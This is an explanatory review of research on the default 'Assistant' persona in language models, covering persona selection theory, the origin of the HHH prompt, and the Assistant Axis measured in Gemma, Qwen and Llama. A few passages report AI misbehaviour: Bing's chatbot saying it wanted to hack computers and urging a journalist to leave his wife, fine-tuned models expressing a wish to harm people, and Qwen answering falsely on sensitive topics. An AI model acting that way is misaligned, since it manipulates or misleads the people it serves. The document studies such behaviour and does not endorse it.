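# The shared structure of persona space and the default assistant character across model families

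## The default assistant character and three explanations of why models share it

AI assistants from competing companies tend to answer as much the same character, one that is helpful, methodical, even-tempered and quick to add a caveat. Researchers call this character the Assistant. It is the persona a language model adopts when nobody has asked it to be anyone else, though the same model can also write as a pirate, a hermit or a bored teenager. The range of such characters, as a model represents them internally, is called persona space. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) found that three open model families arrange this space along nearly the same main dimension, with the default Assistant close to one end. The reason for this similarity is unclear. The work of assisting people might favour one kind of character, the text that all models learn from might supply it,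 or developers might have borrowed it from one another.

### How a base model becomes an assistant

Developers train a language model in two phases. In the first, called pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) throughout an enormous amount of text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to gradually improve its predictions. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and all it does is continue documents.

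A base model given the question "What is the capital of Italy?" may well continue with more quiz questions, while an assistant answers that the capital is Rome. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out that questions often follow other questions in the training data, so another question is a good prediction.

To continue a text well, a model needs a good guess about who wrote it. The forum post *llms roleplay characters* includes some unfinished texts as examples, such as one praising a moisturizer after six weeks of use and another moving a board meeting to Thursday because of a clash in the finance chief's schedule. Anyone finishing them would write as a skincare enthusiast in the first and an executive's assistant in the second. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a fictional example, a story completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks her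 former colleague David to recommend her for a job, but David secretly wants it himself and gives her a lukewarm reference. Writing that plot also requires some representation of what Linda believes and what David wants. According to Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, a base model mimics the author of whatever text it gets and has no default personality.

The default character comes from post-training, in which developers take dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust the model until the Assistant responds the way they like. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which one was preferred over the other. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model directly on those pairs, whereas the older reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate reward model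 to score answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the answers, for example by running a unit test on code. In the post-training handbook *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, preference training teaches taste and RLVR teaches judgment. Most of the character presumably comes from SFT and preference training, since a unit test gives the same result whether or not a friendly remark accompanies the code.

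The resulting character depends on the dialogue format. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a fully post-trained model, a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that normally marks a user's turn. The model treated the line as a field in a programming notebook file and filled in the rest of the file's metadata instead of writing a poem.

### The persona selection model

Observations like these fit a theory that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model. They claim no originality for the idea and credit a line of earlier writers. On their account, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas: many possible characters, each with some probability of being the one who speaks next. Post-training then acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each training example, a prompt *x* with an approved answer *y*, adds weight to the characters who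 would have answered *y* and takes weight from those who wouldn't. In symbols:

P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(persona) × P(y | x, persona)

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a base model's candidates for the Assistant are a joker (60 percent), a brusque expert (30 percent) and a patient tutor (10 percent). The approved answer is a polite step-by-step explanation, which the tutor would give with probability 0.6, the expert with 0.3 and the joker with 0.05. After one such example, the expert's probability is 50 percent and the tutor's is 33 percent. After ten, the tutor's is more than 99 percent.

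The tutor could be someone who loves *The Godfather* or someone who can't stand it. Both would explain things the same way, so this training doesn't change the odds between them. The film the Assistant names therefore depends on what the base model learned from its pretraining text. Something like this seems to happen with Claude, which reports *The Godfather* as a favourite, according to *llms roleplay characters*, although its developer, Anthropic, never told it to.

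Real training is not exact Bayesian updating, and Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of the idea somewhat too strong for the evidence. The looser version explains some odd results. Models trained to write insecure code start to express a desire to harm people, and a model trained to use archaic bird names stated that the United States has 38 states. These results would be hard to explain if training instilled only isolated habits, but they make more sense if each example also carries information about what sort of person would write it.

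Marks and colleagues themselves report a finding that is hard to square with the theory. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decides the task, with heads for a dice calculation and tails for a script to poison a city's water supply. The message stops just before the result, and the model has to finish it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent, while its base model stayed at about even odds across many variants. The model is completing the user's words at that point, yet the result reflects the Assistant's preferences. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) describes the same lean in most of the post-trained cases it covers, and concludes that the assistant is "not just another summoned character". What safety training teaches about users can't easily explain the lean, because safety data contains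 many harmful requests from users and should therefore make the poison task more likely. So a default character may be partly a property of the whole model, and Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona accounts for.

### Where the character came from

The theory describes how training picks out a character, but it doesn't explain why so many developers asked for this one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence on that question. It describes an effort to build a general-purpose assistant that was helpful, honest and harmless. The simplest method was a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen fictional conversations between a person and an AI. When the prompt was placed before a user's question, a base model would continue in the same style. Two Anthropic researchers wrote the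 prompt "in an ad hoc manner" before anyone on the project had built tests to tune it against.

The full text is public, in a file by jareddk, *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens by describing an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable", then gives sample conversations. In one, someone asks whether it's important to add salt when making spaghetti. The assistant checks that the person means the cooking water, explains what salt does to taste, admits it doesn't know whether the difference is noticeable once there's a sauce, and proposes an experiment with two pots. In another, someone asks about Bangladesh's June 1996 election. The assistant recommends looking it up, gives a hazy answer when pressed, and asks the person to double-check. In a long exchange about a friend's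 unruly child, the assistant responds much as a counsellor would. Later chatbots have a recognisably similar manner.

None of the prompt's fourteen conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. Models given the prompt often avoided harmful behaviour anyway, which Askell and colleagues attributed to the AI "personality" it conveyed. The models generalized from examples of the assistant's manner to conduct that the prompt didn't demonstrate.

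They also made the manner permanent through context distillation, which trains a new model to predict, without the prompt, what the old model predicted with it. If C is the prompt and X is the text to predict, the training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the old model's P(X | C) and the new model's P(X). People then chatted with the models and chose the more helpful and honest of two replies, and those choices could be used for preference training. If both replies came from a model already in character, the choices would refine that character rather than introduce a different one.

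ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within weeks Shanahan (2022) was testing its limits in *Early Conversations with ChatGPT*. Its manner soon spread to other developers' models. According to *mode collapse*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, researchers and companies used ChatGPT to generate, rate and rewrite samples, often to build competing models, and those models came to imitate it. This happened even to models whose developers had done no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The page also mentions, as a curiosity, that Claude 2 and 3 had a ChatGPT-like personality, although Anthropic had trained them by a different method that relies on feedback from AI.

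In *the void*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025) draws on this history to argue that a model asked to play the Assistant had to guess at most of its character. The Assistant was invented before any such being existed, so the training text held no record of how one behaves. The original description covered how the character should treat users but left out nearly everything else, such as what it cares about and what it is like underneath the politeness. After the product succeeded, other developers built assistants to the same outline, and the web filled with chatbot transcripts and commentary, from which later models learned what an AI assistant is supposed to be like.

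In a reply to nostalgebraist, Chris Leong points out that developers now put much more effort into detailed specifications of how their models should behave, so the assistant character is less of a void than it used to be. Richard Ngo, in another reply, argues that human identities start out just as underspecified and that people fill them in over time.

Nostalgebraist's argument doesn't rule out that other developers could have arrived at much the same character without copying. Two people writing quickly, with no tests to satisfy, produced a courteous professional who asks what you mean and admits doubt. They may have invented this character, or they may have written what almost anybody would write if asked to imagine a good assistant.

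### What "the same character" can mean

To say that models share a character is to say one of several things, and telling them apart takes a little geometry. While a model reads or writes a token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper. A list of several thousand is an arrow too, in a space nobody can picture, and the arithmetic carries over unchanged. Directions in this space can correspond to traits: average the activations while a model writes warmly, subtract the average while it writes coldly, and the difference is an arrow pointing from cold to warm. Cosine similarity measures how far two arrows agree in direction:

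cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is calculated by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by both vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the result, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0.

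Comparing two different models takes one more step, because the seventeenth number in Gemma's list doesn't correspond to the seventeenth in Qwen's. Researchers therefore have both models play the same set of roles. Within each model, they find the direction along which the roles differ most, called the first principal component or PC1. Each role's loading is its cosine similarity with PC1. If the same roles load high in both models and the same roles load low, the models have the same main dimension in the only sense available.

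There are three separate claims here. The first is that models organise personas along the same main dimension. The second is that their default characters sit at the same place on that dimension. The third and strongest is that the defaults match on every trait, including warmth, bluntness and humour.

Suppose two models both spread their characters out from theatrical (−1) to businesslike (+1) and, to a lesser degree, from dry (−1) to warm (+1). One default sits at (0.9, 0.4) and the other at (0.9, −0.4). The defaults share the same position on the same main dimension, but one assistant consoles a user who has lost a job and the other hands over a checklist. The real models somewhat resemble this example. Lu and colleagues listed the five traits, out of 240, closest to each model's default. Gemma's list included calm and methodical, Qwen's included pensive and educational, and Llama's included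 patient and diplomatic. These short lists show that the defaults differ in their top traits, but not how much their full profiles differ.

Models that share a dimension don't necessarily share a position on it either. A base model can order characters the same way along the dimension and have no default character. If a company trained its model to always be a pirate, the dimension might well stay the same while the default moved to the opposite end.

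Profiles may also be changing over time. nostalgebraist (2026), in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, describes older chat models as more templated and generic than Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, whose personas seem less coherent. This is one reader's impression. If it's right, assistants from 2023 would resemble each other more than current ones do.

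### Job, text or copying

Two species may look alike because they adapted separately to the same conditions or because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor. Language models may share a character for similar reasons, or because one copied the other.

According to the job explanation, the character is an attractor, meaning that different starting points and training methods all lead to it. An assistant has to deal with strangers, on any subject, in writing, and a patient and orderly manner gets the work done while offending few of them. Raters prefer such answers, so training drifts toward them wherever it starts. Microsoft's Bing chatbot is a difficult case for this explanation because it had much the same job, yet it told the journalist Kevin Roose that it wanted to hack other computers and encouraged him to leave his wife, as Understanding AI recounts. A defender can answer that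 nobody wanted to keep that character, and that selection works by dropping such characters. This is fair, but it means that developers and the public select the default character over several product cycles, and a single training run need not produce it.

The text explanation is that models share this character because developers train on largely overlapping collections of web pages and books. These are full of consultants, teachers and reviewers, so every base model has similar characters to draw on when it is trained to be helpful. In *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the longer post, Anthropic says that human-like behaviour is the default and that the company wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Text about AI systems can also have specific effects. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements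 that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

People disagree about how much such text matters after heavy post-training. In the comments on nostalgebraist's essay, evhub supposes that there are only two possible personas, a good one and a bad one. More writing about misbehaving AI might shift their relative weight by "a couple bits", where one bit doubles the odds, but evhub argues that post-training applies orders of magnitude more pressure and outweighs that shift. The commenter janus replies that traces of earlier chatbots in the training text deeply influence later models, and that post-training can transform this influence but has trouble erasing it. The tutor example above suggests that both can be right, about different traits, since ten polite explanations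 moved the odds between tutor and expert by ten bits but did not change the odds on *The Godfather*.

According to the copying explanation, models share a character because developers copied each other's prompts, example answers and outputs, and that character is simply the one the first developer happened to use. If the fourteen conversations written by two people at Anthropic had shown a sardonic assistant, today's assistants might be sardonic too.

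The explanations come apart most clearly when a developer or researcher changes one ingredient and leaves the others alone.

| Changed alone | If the job selects the character | If text supplies it | If developers copied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, with similar pretraining text | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Post-training recipe, still for an assistant | Stays | Mostly stays | Moves |
| Pretraining text | Stays | Moves | Stays, if the recipe carries the character |

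Swapping the base model therefore provides only weak evidence, since the character should survive under all three explanations. Changing the recipe tests the copying explanation, and changing the text tests the text explanation. The job explanation predicts no change in any of the experiments in the table, so they can support it only by ruling out the other two. A direct test would change the job, for example by training a model to be a debating opponent, and check whether the character changes too.

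The explanations based on text and on copying overlap. *what is the base model simulation of human ai assistant* mentions a case from Anthropic's model card for Claude 4, in which an early version of the model sometimes wrote passages resembling published transcripts from an experiment on an earlier Claude. In such a case, a chatbot's words reach its successor through the web, without any developer choosing to reuse them. Text from before chatbots and text from after them are therefore separate possible sources of the character, and an experiment that removes only the recent text tests whether the older text could have supplied it alone.

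Different explanations could account for different parts of the default character. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reports a similar split for sycophancy in five families of open models. Base models already weigh a claim by who makes it, while post-training adds the habit of giving up a stated answer when the user objects, and recipes differ in that habit. For the default character, shared text is the natural candidate to explain the shared dimension, because Lu and colleagues found nearly the same components in Gemma's base model. The position of the default could still depend more on the job or on copying, and the differences between Gemma, Qwen and Llama could come more from each company's own recipe.

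In practice, it's hard to change only one factor. A model trained only on old books still needs example conversations before it can work as an assistant, and if a current assistant writes them, the model learns that assistant's manner too. Even with a new training recipe, the people rating the answers may favor ones that sound like ChatGPT because they have spent years getting used to it.

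## The Assistant Axis in Gemma, Qwen and Llama

Lu and colleagues made the most direct measurement of the likeness inside Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The last figure in each name is the model's size in billions of adjustable numbers. They published the work in January 2026, and ICML, a machine-learning conference, later accepted it. All three models have open weights, so anyone can download them and record their activations, which outsiders can't do with ChatGPT or Claude. According to a summary from Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, they chose these models to cover a range of families and sizes.

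### From 275 roles to a cloud of points

The researchers listed 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Some are occupations (editor, consultant), some are types of person (gamer, procrastinator), and some are not human (ghost, hive, and egregore, an occult term for a group mind). For each role, Claude wrote five system prompts, which are instructions given to a model before a conversation about how to behave. One sample prompt for a programmer is an instruction to be someone who loves to spend time debugging.

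Each model then answered the same 240 questions for every role, once under each of the role's five prompts, which produced 1,200 answers per role and 330,000 per model. The researchers wanted questions that different characters would answer differently. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and a diplomatic character would presumably be gentler about them than an acerbic one. To capture the default character, the researchers put the same questions to each model another five times, once with no system prompt and four times with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

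A model told to play a lawyer may instead reply that it is a language model but can explain some law. A second model, GPT-4.1 mini, therefore sorted the answers as fully in character, partly in character (the model still calls itself an AI but has some of the role's attributes), or not in character. The researchers dropped the last group and kept the other two separate, so a role could yield up to two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot", each based on at least ten answers. This gave 448 vectors for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama, so at least 188 of Qwen's roles and 102 of Llama's have two. Llama's lower count fits its behaviour elsewhere in the study, where it often takes on a human identity straight away and so gives fewer partly in-character answers.

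The researchers computed each role's vector by averaging the model's middle-layer activations over the tokens of all the answers in a group. They asked every role the same questions, so the subject matter of the answers should mostly cancel out and leave the character's way of answering. It cancels out less completely for a role with only ten or twenty usable answers, because those cover a small part of the question list.

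### Principal component analysis

The result for each model is a set of about four hundred points in a space of several thousand dimensions. Lu and colleagues summarised it with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the points vary most.

In an invented example with two numbers per role, the consultant's vector is (9, 6), the ghost's is (1, 0), the teenager's is (4.4, 3.8) and the chef's is (5.6, 2.2). Their average is (5, 3). Subtracting it from each vector gives (4, 3) for the consultant, (−4, −3) for the ghost, (−0.6, 0.8) for the teenager and (0.6, −0.8) for the chef. The subtraction removes whatever all the roles have in common, such as the fact that the model is answering a question in English.

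Now take an arrow of length 1 and point it in any direction. Multiplying a role's centred vector by the arrow, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the role's position along the arrow. If the positions are far from zero, the arrow points along a direction in which the roles differ a lot. PCA looks for the arrow w₁ that makes the sum of the squared positions as large as possible:

w₁ = the w of length 1 that maximises Σᵣ (w · (vᵣ − v̄))²

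Here vᵣ is the vector of role r and v̄ is the average over all roles. In the example, the best arrow, PC1, is (0.8, 0.6). The consultant's position on it is 5, the ghost's is −5, and the teenager and the chef are both at 0, so the squares add up to 50. The second component is the best arrow at right angles to the first. In the example it is (−0.6, 0.8), which puts the teenager at 1 and the chef at −1, so the squares add up to 2. PC1 therefore accounts for 50/52 of the variance, or 96 percent.

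The calculation produces a direction without using any information about what the roles mean, so a person has to look at the roles at each end and name the direction. Lu and colleagues named their components this way, and they acknowledge that the names for the later ones are loose.

In each model, the vectors vary mostly along a small number of directions. Llama's 377 vectors could vary along up to 376 directions, but 19 components cover 70 percent of their variance. The same share takes 8 components in Qwen and 4 in Gemma. Across 18,777 responses to real chat messages, the components of persona space explain between 19.4 and 33.6 percent of the variation in activations, depending on the model. Most of the rest probably concerns the content and grammar of the response.

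### Comparing arrows that live in different spaces

If PC1 were (0.8, 0.6) in two models, we would learn almost nothing from the match, because a coordinate in one model doesn't correspond to the same coordinate in the other. Each model starts training from random numbers, so the order of its coordinates is largely arbitrary.

De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested whether the individual numbers in one model's internal representation correspond to those in another's, using twelve fairly small models. They fed 627 sentences to pairs of models, matched each number in one model to the most closely correlated number in the other, and tested the matches on sentences they had held back. The average correlation was 0.27. It was still 0.25 after they rotated one model's space at random, which mixes all its numbers together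 but preserves the distances between points. Even two copies of the same model, trained from different random starting points, reached only 0.30. The original numbers matched better than the rotated ones in every pair, so the numbering isn't entirely arbitrary, but the correspondence is too weak to compare two models' personas number by number.

Rotation preserves the distances between the roles, so if the consultant is close to the reviewer and far from the ghost, it stays that way. Lu and colleagues therefore correlate the roles' loadings in one model with their loadings in another.

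Here is an invented case with five roles:

| Role | Loading in model A | Loading in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reviewer | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Teenager | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bard | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Ghost | −0.7 | −0.7 |

Both columns average zero, so the correlation can be calculated without first subtracting the means. The products of the two loadings in each row add up to 1.29. The squares in column A add up to 1.36 and those in column B to 1.26, so the correlation is 1.29 / √(1.36 × 1.26), or about 0.99. The order of the consultant and the reviewer differs between the models, but this hardly affects the correlation because the gap between those two and the ghost is much larger.

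A high correlation means that the roles come in nearly the same order with nearly the same relative spacing. The dimension could still be stronger in one model than in the other, since halving all the loadings in column B would leave the correlation at 0.99. The sign is arbitrary because PCA can return a direction or its exact opposite, so researchers flip one if necessary to give the same roles positive loadings in both models.

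### What the three models share

Role loadings on PC1 have a correlation above 0.92 for every pair of models, so a straight-line fit from one model's loadings can predict about 85 percent (0.92 squared) or more of the variation in another's. The bohemian, the trickster and the bard are at one end of PC1, along with the ghost and the leviathan in Llama. Roles such as analyst, evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at the other end.

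The paper lists the same extreme roles for post-trained Gemma in the main text and for Gemma's base model in an appendix, so one of the two lists must be mislabeled. The error makes little difference to PC1, because the appendix's other list also has bohemian and bard at one end and engineer, reviewer and evaluator at the other.

The agreement weakens after the first component. The researchers also ran the whole procedure on 240 character traits instead of roles, and the table shows both sets of correlations.

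| Component | Pairs that include Gemma | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, PC1 | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Roles, PC2 | below 0.61 | 0.89 |
| Roles, PC3 | near 0 | 0.56 |
| Traits, PC1 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama | above 0.81 |
| Traits, PC2 | above 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Traits, PC3 | above 0.72 | 0.91 |

In Qwen and Llama, the second role component runs from group minds (swarm, hive, egregore) to ordinary individuals (teenager, amateur, procrastinator). Gemma's second component runs from the chef, bartender and playwright to the theorist and synthesizer, which looks more like a contrast between informal and systematic roles. The third component differs across all three models. Qwen's contrasts caregivers with hackers and spies, Llama's contrasts idealists with robots and mathematicians, and Gemma's contrasts solitary scholars with teachers.

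All three models got the same roles, prompts and questions, nearly all written with the help of one other model. The comparison requires shared materials, but these might also produce the agreement, since any competent model will write something flowery when asked to play a bard. They can't be the whole explanation, because the second and third components come from the same materials and agree much less well across the models. They could still explain part of the agreement on PC1, though what PC1 measures is a separate question.

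Gemma also differs from the other models in a comparison that used another method. *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (2026) describes each model's directions by their relation to a shared set of reference points, which puts models of different sizes into a common space. It compares directions for behaviours such as refusal, toxicity and sycophancy across five models from different families. Most pairs without Gemma agree strongly on most directions, but pairs with Gemma have cosines of only 0.04 to 0.32 on most behaviours and slightly negative ones for factual and scientific content. Size is unlikely to explain Gemma's differences in Lu and colleagues' study, because Gemma's 27 billion parameters are much closer to Qwen's 32 billion than Qwen's are to Llama's 70 billion.

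A trait's vector is the difference between two averages, so traits needed a slightly different procedure. For each trait, the model answered under five prompts that called for it and five that called for its opposite. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 100, and the researchers kept a trait only if the two kinds of prompt produced clearly different scores often enough. Traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm lie at one end of the first component, and flippant, mercurial and bitter lie at the other. In Gemma and Qwen, this component mainly separates self-controlled characters from volatile ones, while in Llama it has more to do with whether a character is agreeable or antagonistic. The trait spaces are also low-dimensional, with 4 components covering 70 percent of the variance in Gemma and Qwen and 7 in Llama.

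Other lists of traits can give a different first component. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a PCA of 385 trait directions. The first component explains 37 percent of the variance and concerns intellectual competence and refinement. The second explains 22 percent and separates warm traits from hostile and withdrawn ones. These are also the two main dimensions people use to judge one another's personalities. Calm and methodical would fit the competent end well enough, so the two papers' first components may overlap, but they are not identical.

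### Where the default character sits

Lu and colleagues computed the components from the role vectors alone, then placed the default Assistant among them. For each component, they measured the default's distance from the nearer end of the roles' range, as a fraction of that range. Among the first ten components, the default is near an extreme only on PC1, where this distance is 0.03. On the other nine it is between 0.27 and 0.50, where 0.50 is the exact middle.

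The calculation did not force the default assistant to an end of PC1. But the result isn't fully independent of the role data, because that data includes partly-in-character vectors, which come from answers where the model still calls itself an AI.

The three Assistants share this position but not their top traits, as noted earlier. Here are the five roles and five traits closest to each model's default activations, and the five most distant of each:

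| | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest roles | generalist, witness, specialist, synthesizer, summarizer | interpreter, generalist, facilitator, collaborator, moderator | generalist, interpreter, synthesizer, teacher, reviewer |
| Most distant roles | fool, zealot, poet, hoarder, narcissist | poet, leviathan, pirate, comedian, eldritch | procrastinator, fool, hoarder, narcissist, zealot |
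| Closest traits | calm, methodical, structuralist, moderate, conscientious | pensive, educational, meticulous, earnest, generous | strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous, supportive |
| Most distant traits | poetic, petty, zealous, romantic, disorganized | flippant, impulsive, nonchalant, irreverent, goofy | edgy, petty, irreverent, sarcastic, flippant |

Lu and colleagues describe Gemma's Assistant as emotionally regulated and systematic, Qwen's as pedagogical and thoughtful, and Llama's as socially intelligent and warm. The generalist is the only role among the closest to the Assistant in all three models, and no trait is among the closest in all three. Some of that difference may only be wording, since methodical, meticulous and conscientious are near-synonyms. The models seem to overlap more clearly in the traits most distant from the Assistant. Qwen's and Llama's Assistants are both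 far from flippant and irreverent, and Gemma's and Llama's are both far from petty.

### The Assistant Axis

The position of the default on PC1 led the researchers to define a direction that measures distance from the Assistant outright. They took the model's average activation when it answers as itself and subtracted the average of the role vectors:

a = d − (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ

Here d is the average default activation, and r₁ to r_N are the vectors for roles the model played fully in character, this time without the partly in-character ones. The vector a, the Assistant Axis, points from the average character toward the Assistant. Scaling the axis to length 1 and taking its dot product with any activation gives a number for how Assistant-like the model's state is at that moment.

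The axis is similar to PC1 but not identical. Their cosine similarity is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer. These values are high, because two random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, but a cosine of 0.71 still corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The invented example can show how such a gap might arise. Suppose every vector has a third number, which is 0 for all the roles and 5 for the default, and the default otherwise matches the consultant, which puts it at (9, 6, 5). The third number doesn't vary among the roles, so PCA on the roles gives a PC1 of (0.8, 0.6, 0). The axis is the default minus the average role, (4, 3, 5), and its cosine with PC1 is 0.71. As in the real models, the default is at the very end of PC1 and in the middle of PC2, but half of its squared distance from the average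 role comes from the third number, which is the same for every role.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on what counts as one individual in a language model, and Anthropic's summary both use the name "Assistant Axis" loosely, for PC1 itself. Lu and colleagues reserve the name for the subtraction and recommend that others do the same, because PC1 may not have the same meaning in every model. They found an exception in Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier release from the same family as Llama 3.3, where PC1 didn't clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest and the default Assistant wasn't at either end of it.

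In its summary, Anthropic takes the agreement among three models as a sign of something general in how language models organise characters. The exception bears on that claim because it is a close relative of one of the three, yet it lacks the pattern, at least in its first component. The subtraction can't show whether the pattern is general, since it produces a direction for any model, whatever its roles look like. Lu and colleagues called the axis "the leading component" of persona space in the abstract of the January paper, but they dropped that phrase from the abstract of the conference version, which says only that the axis exists in the models' activation space.

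In Qwen, the traits nearest the Assistant end of the axis include transparent, grounded and flexible, while those nearest the other end include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. Later studies have kept the definition of the axis but changed the details. *Many Are My Names* (2026), for example, contrasts the Assistant with only four personas and reverses the direction of the axis.

### Pushing a model along the axis

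Lu and colleagues also tried steering, because where activations lie doesn't show whether the axis influences what a model writes. At every token, they added a multiple of the axis to the activations at a middle layer, scaling the addition to the typical length of activations at that layer.

The test used 50 roles that lie near the Assistant, such as debugger, lawyer and researcher. Unsteered models tend to play these roles while still calling themselves an AI, so steering has room to change how they identify themselves. Each role had four system prompts, and each prompt was paired with five questions: who the model is, what its name is, where it came from, whether it is a large language model, and whether it is role-playing. This produced 1,000 answers for each steering strength. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, judged whether each answer came from the Assistant, a human character, a nonhuman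 one or a mystical one.

All three models gave up the Assistant's identity more often when steered away from it, but they replaced it with different things.

Of the three models, Qwen was the most likely to claim to be human when steered. Without steering, it identified itself as a language model from Alibaba even when prompted to play an economist or a debugger. With steering, it said as the economist that it was born in São Paulo, and as the debugger that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience.

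Gemma rarely claimed to be human. In the role of a judge, it ordinarily introduced itself as an AI named Judge LawBot and warned that it couldn't give real legal advice. When steered, it instead began "I am the gavel" and spoke as the spirit of judgement.

Llama abandoned the Assistant persona most readily of the three models, adopting human and nonhuman characters about equally often. Even without steering, it gave its name as Ethan Thompson when playing a planner. When asked directly, though, the unsteered model normally admitted to being a language model or playing a role. Under steering it denied this, and the planner called itself Ka'zion and spoke of gazing into the whispers of the cosmos.

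With very strong steering, Gemma and Llama fell into this mystical and theatrical style whatever their role was, and Qwen sometimes did too. Anthropic suggests in its summary that this style may be what the extreme of "average role-playing" looks like. The axis points away from an average that includes ghosts, bards and oracles, so some theatricality is unsurprising. Strong steering also pushes the activations outside the model's normal range and eventually degrades the text, so one shouldn't read too much into the most extreme answers.

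Steering along PC1 instead of the axis had much the same effects, except that Qwen produced even more human biographies and fewer mystics. In separate tests, steering the models toward the Assistant made harmful answers considerably rarer, while steering them away made such answers slightly more common. Steering along the axis therefore partly controls whether a model stays in its default character, and the same study found that the axis can also be used to detect when a model slips out of that character during a conversation.

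The steering results are weaker evidence of similarity across models than the correlations are. In each model, steering away from the Assistant first makes the model stop describing itself as an AI. The persona it adopts instead varies by model, and these differences must come from something other than the shared dimension.

### Other languages, other roles and other models

Lu and colleagues note that they studied only dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. None was a frontier model, and none reasoned at length before answering, since the researchers switched off Qwen's thinking mode. They suggest repeating the work on frontier models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their parts. They also note that their list of roles is probably incomplete, and that some of what makes up the Assistant may not lie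 along a straight line in activation space or may not show up in activations at all.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, by Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), is the follow-up closest to the original. They drew 30 roles and 50 questions at random from the original lists, translated them with GPT-5.6 Sol, and extracted an Assistant Axis from Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages. The English axis from this smaller set has a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, and two runs of the smaller version have a cosine of 0.969 with each other. The axis therefore depends fairly little on which of the 275 roles are used to compute it.

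The axis is much less robust to a change of language. The axes for different languages all lie in the same model's space, so a direct cosine is meaningful here. The Spanish axis has a cosine of 0.911 with the English one, the Swahili axis 0.378, and the average for the thirty other languages is 0.743. Noise can't explain most of this difference, because two separate Swahili extractions have a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Qwen's default character also lies further from the Assistant end of the English axis in every other language than it does in English.

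In Qwen, the larger a language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, the closer its axis is to the English one (rank correlation 0.774). Yoo and colleagues found the same trend in Gemma (0.834) and a weaker one in Llama (0.482). This is roughly what one would expect if the character comes from pretraining text, because a model trained on little Swahili text has few examples of Swahili-speaking consultants to learn from. But developers probably also have less post-training data in Swahili than in Spanish, and Qwen's developers haven't released their pretraining or post-training data. The translations, which nobody checked by hand, may also be worse in languages with less text.

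Chinese doesn't fit the trend. It has one of the largest shares of the web, and Alibaba presumably trained Qwen on even more Chinese than that share suggests, yet the cosine between the Chinese and English axes is only 0.621. The Chinese axis is also the longest of the 31, so the default and the played roles are further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues think the Chinese-speaking Assistant may include some rule-following that the English-speaking one lacks, because Qwen models refuse or answer falsely on politically sensitive topics in Chinese. If they're right, a developer's training choices can change the direction of the axis in a single language.

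Changing the roles affects PC1 more than sampling from the original list affects the axis. In *The Granularity Axis*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the 240 questions but used 75 social roles on five levels, from a worried parent through a hospital administrator to the president of the World Bank. They tested two sizes each of Qwen 3 and Llama 3.1. In all four models, PC1 runs from individuals to large institutions, and its cosine with a direct contrast between the two is about 0.96 or higher. In the two smaller models, that contrast has a cosine of only 0.23 and 0.35 with the Assistant Axis. The default character is nearest the third or fourth of the five levels, whereas it is at an extreme among Lu and colleagues' roles. A list without ghosts and bards thus gives a different first component, although that component still represents the same contrast in Qwen and Llama.

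Qin and colleagues also found that PC1 explains less of the variance in Llama than in Qwen at comparable sizes (31 percent in Llama 3.1 70B and 46 percent in Qwen 3 32B). This matches the earlier finding that Llama 3.3 needs 19 components and Qwen needs 8, and suggests that Llama's characters vary along more dimensions regardless of which roles are prompted.
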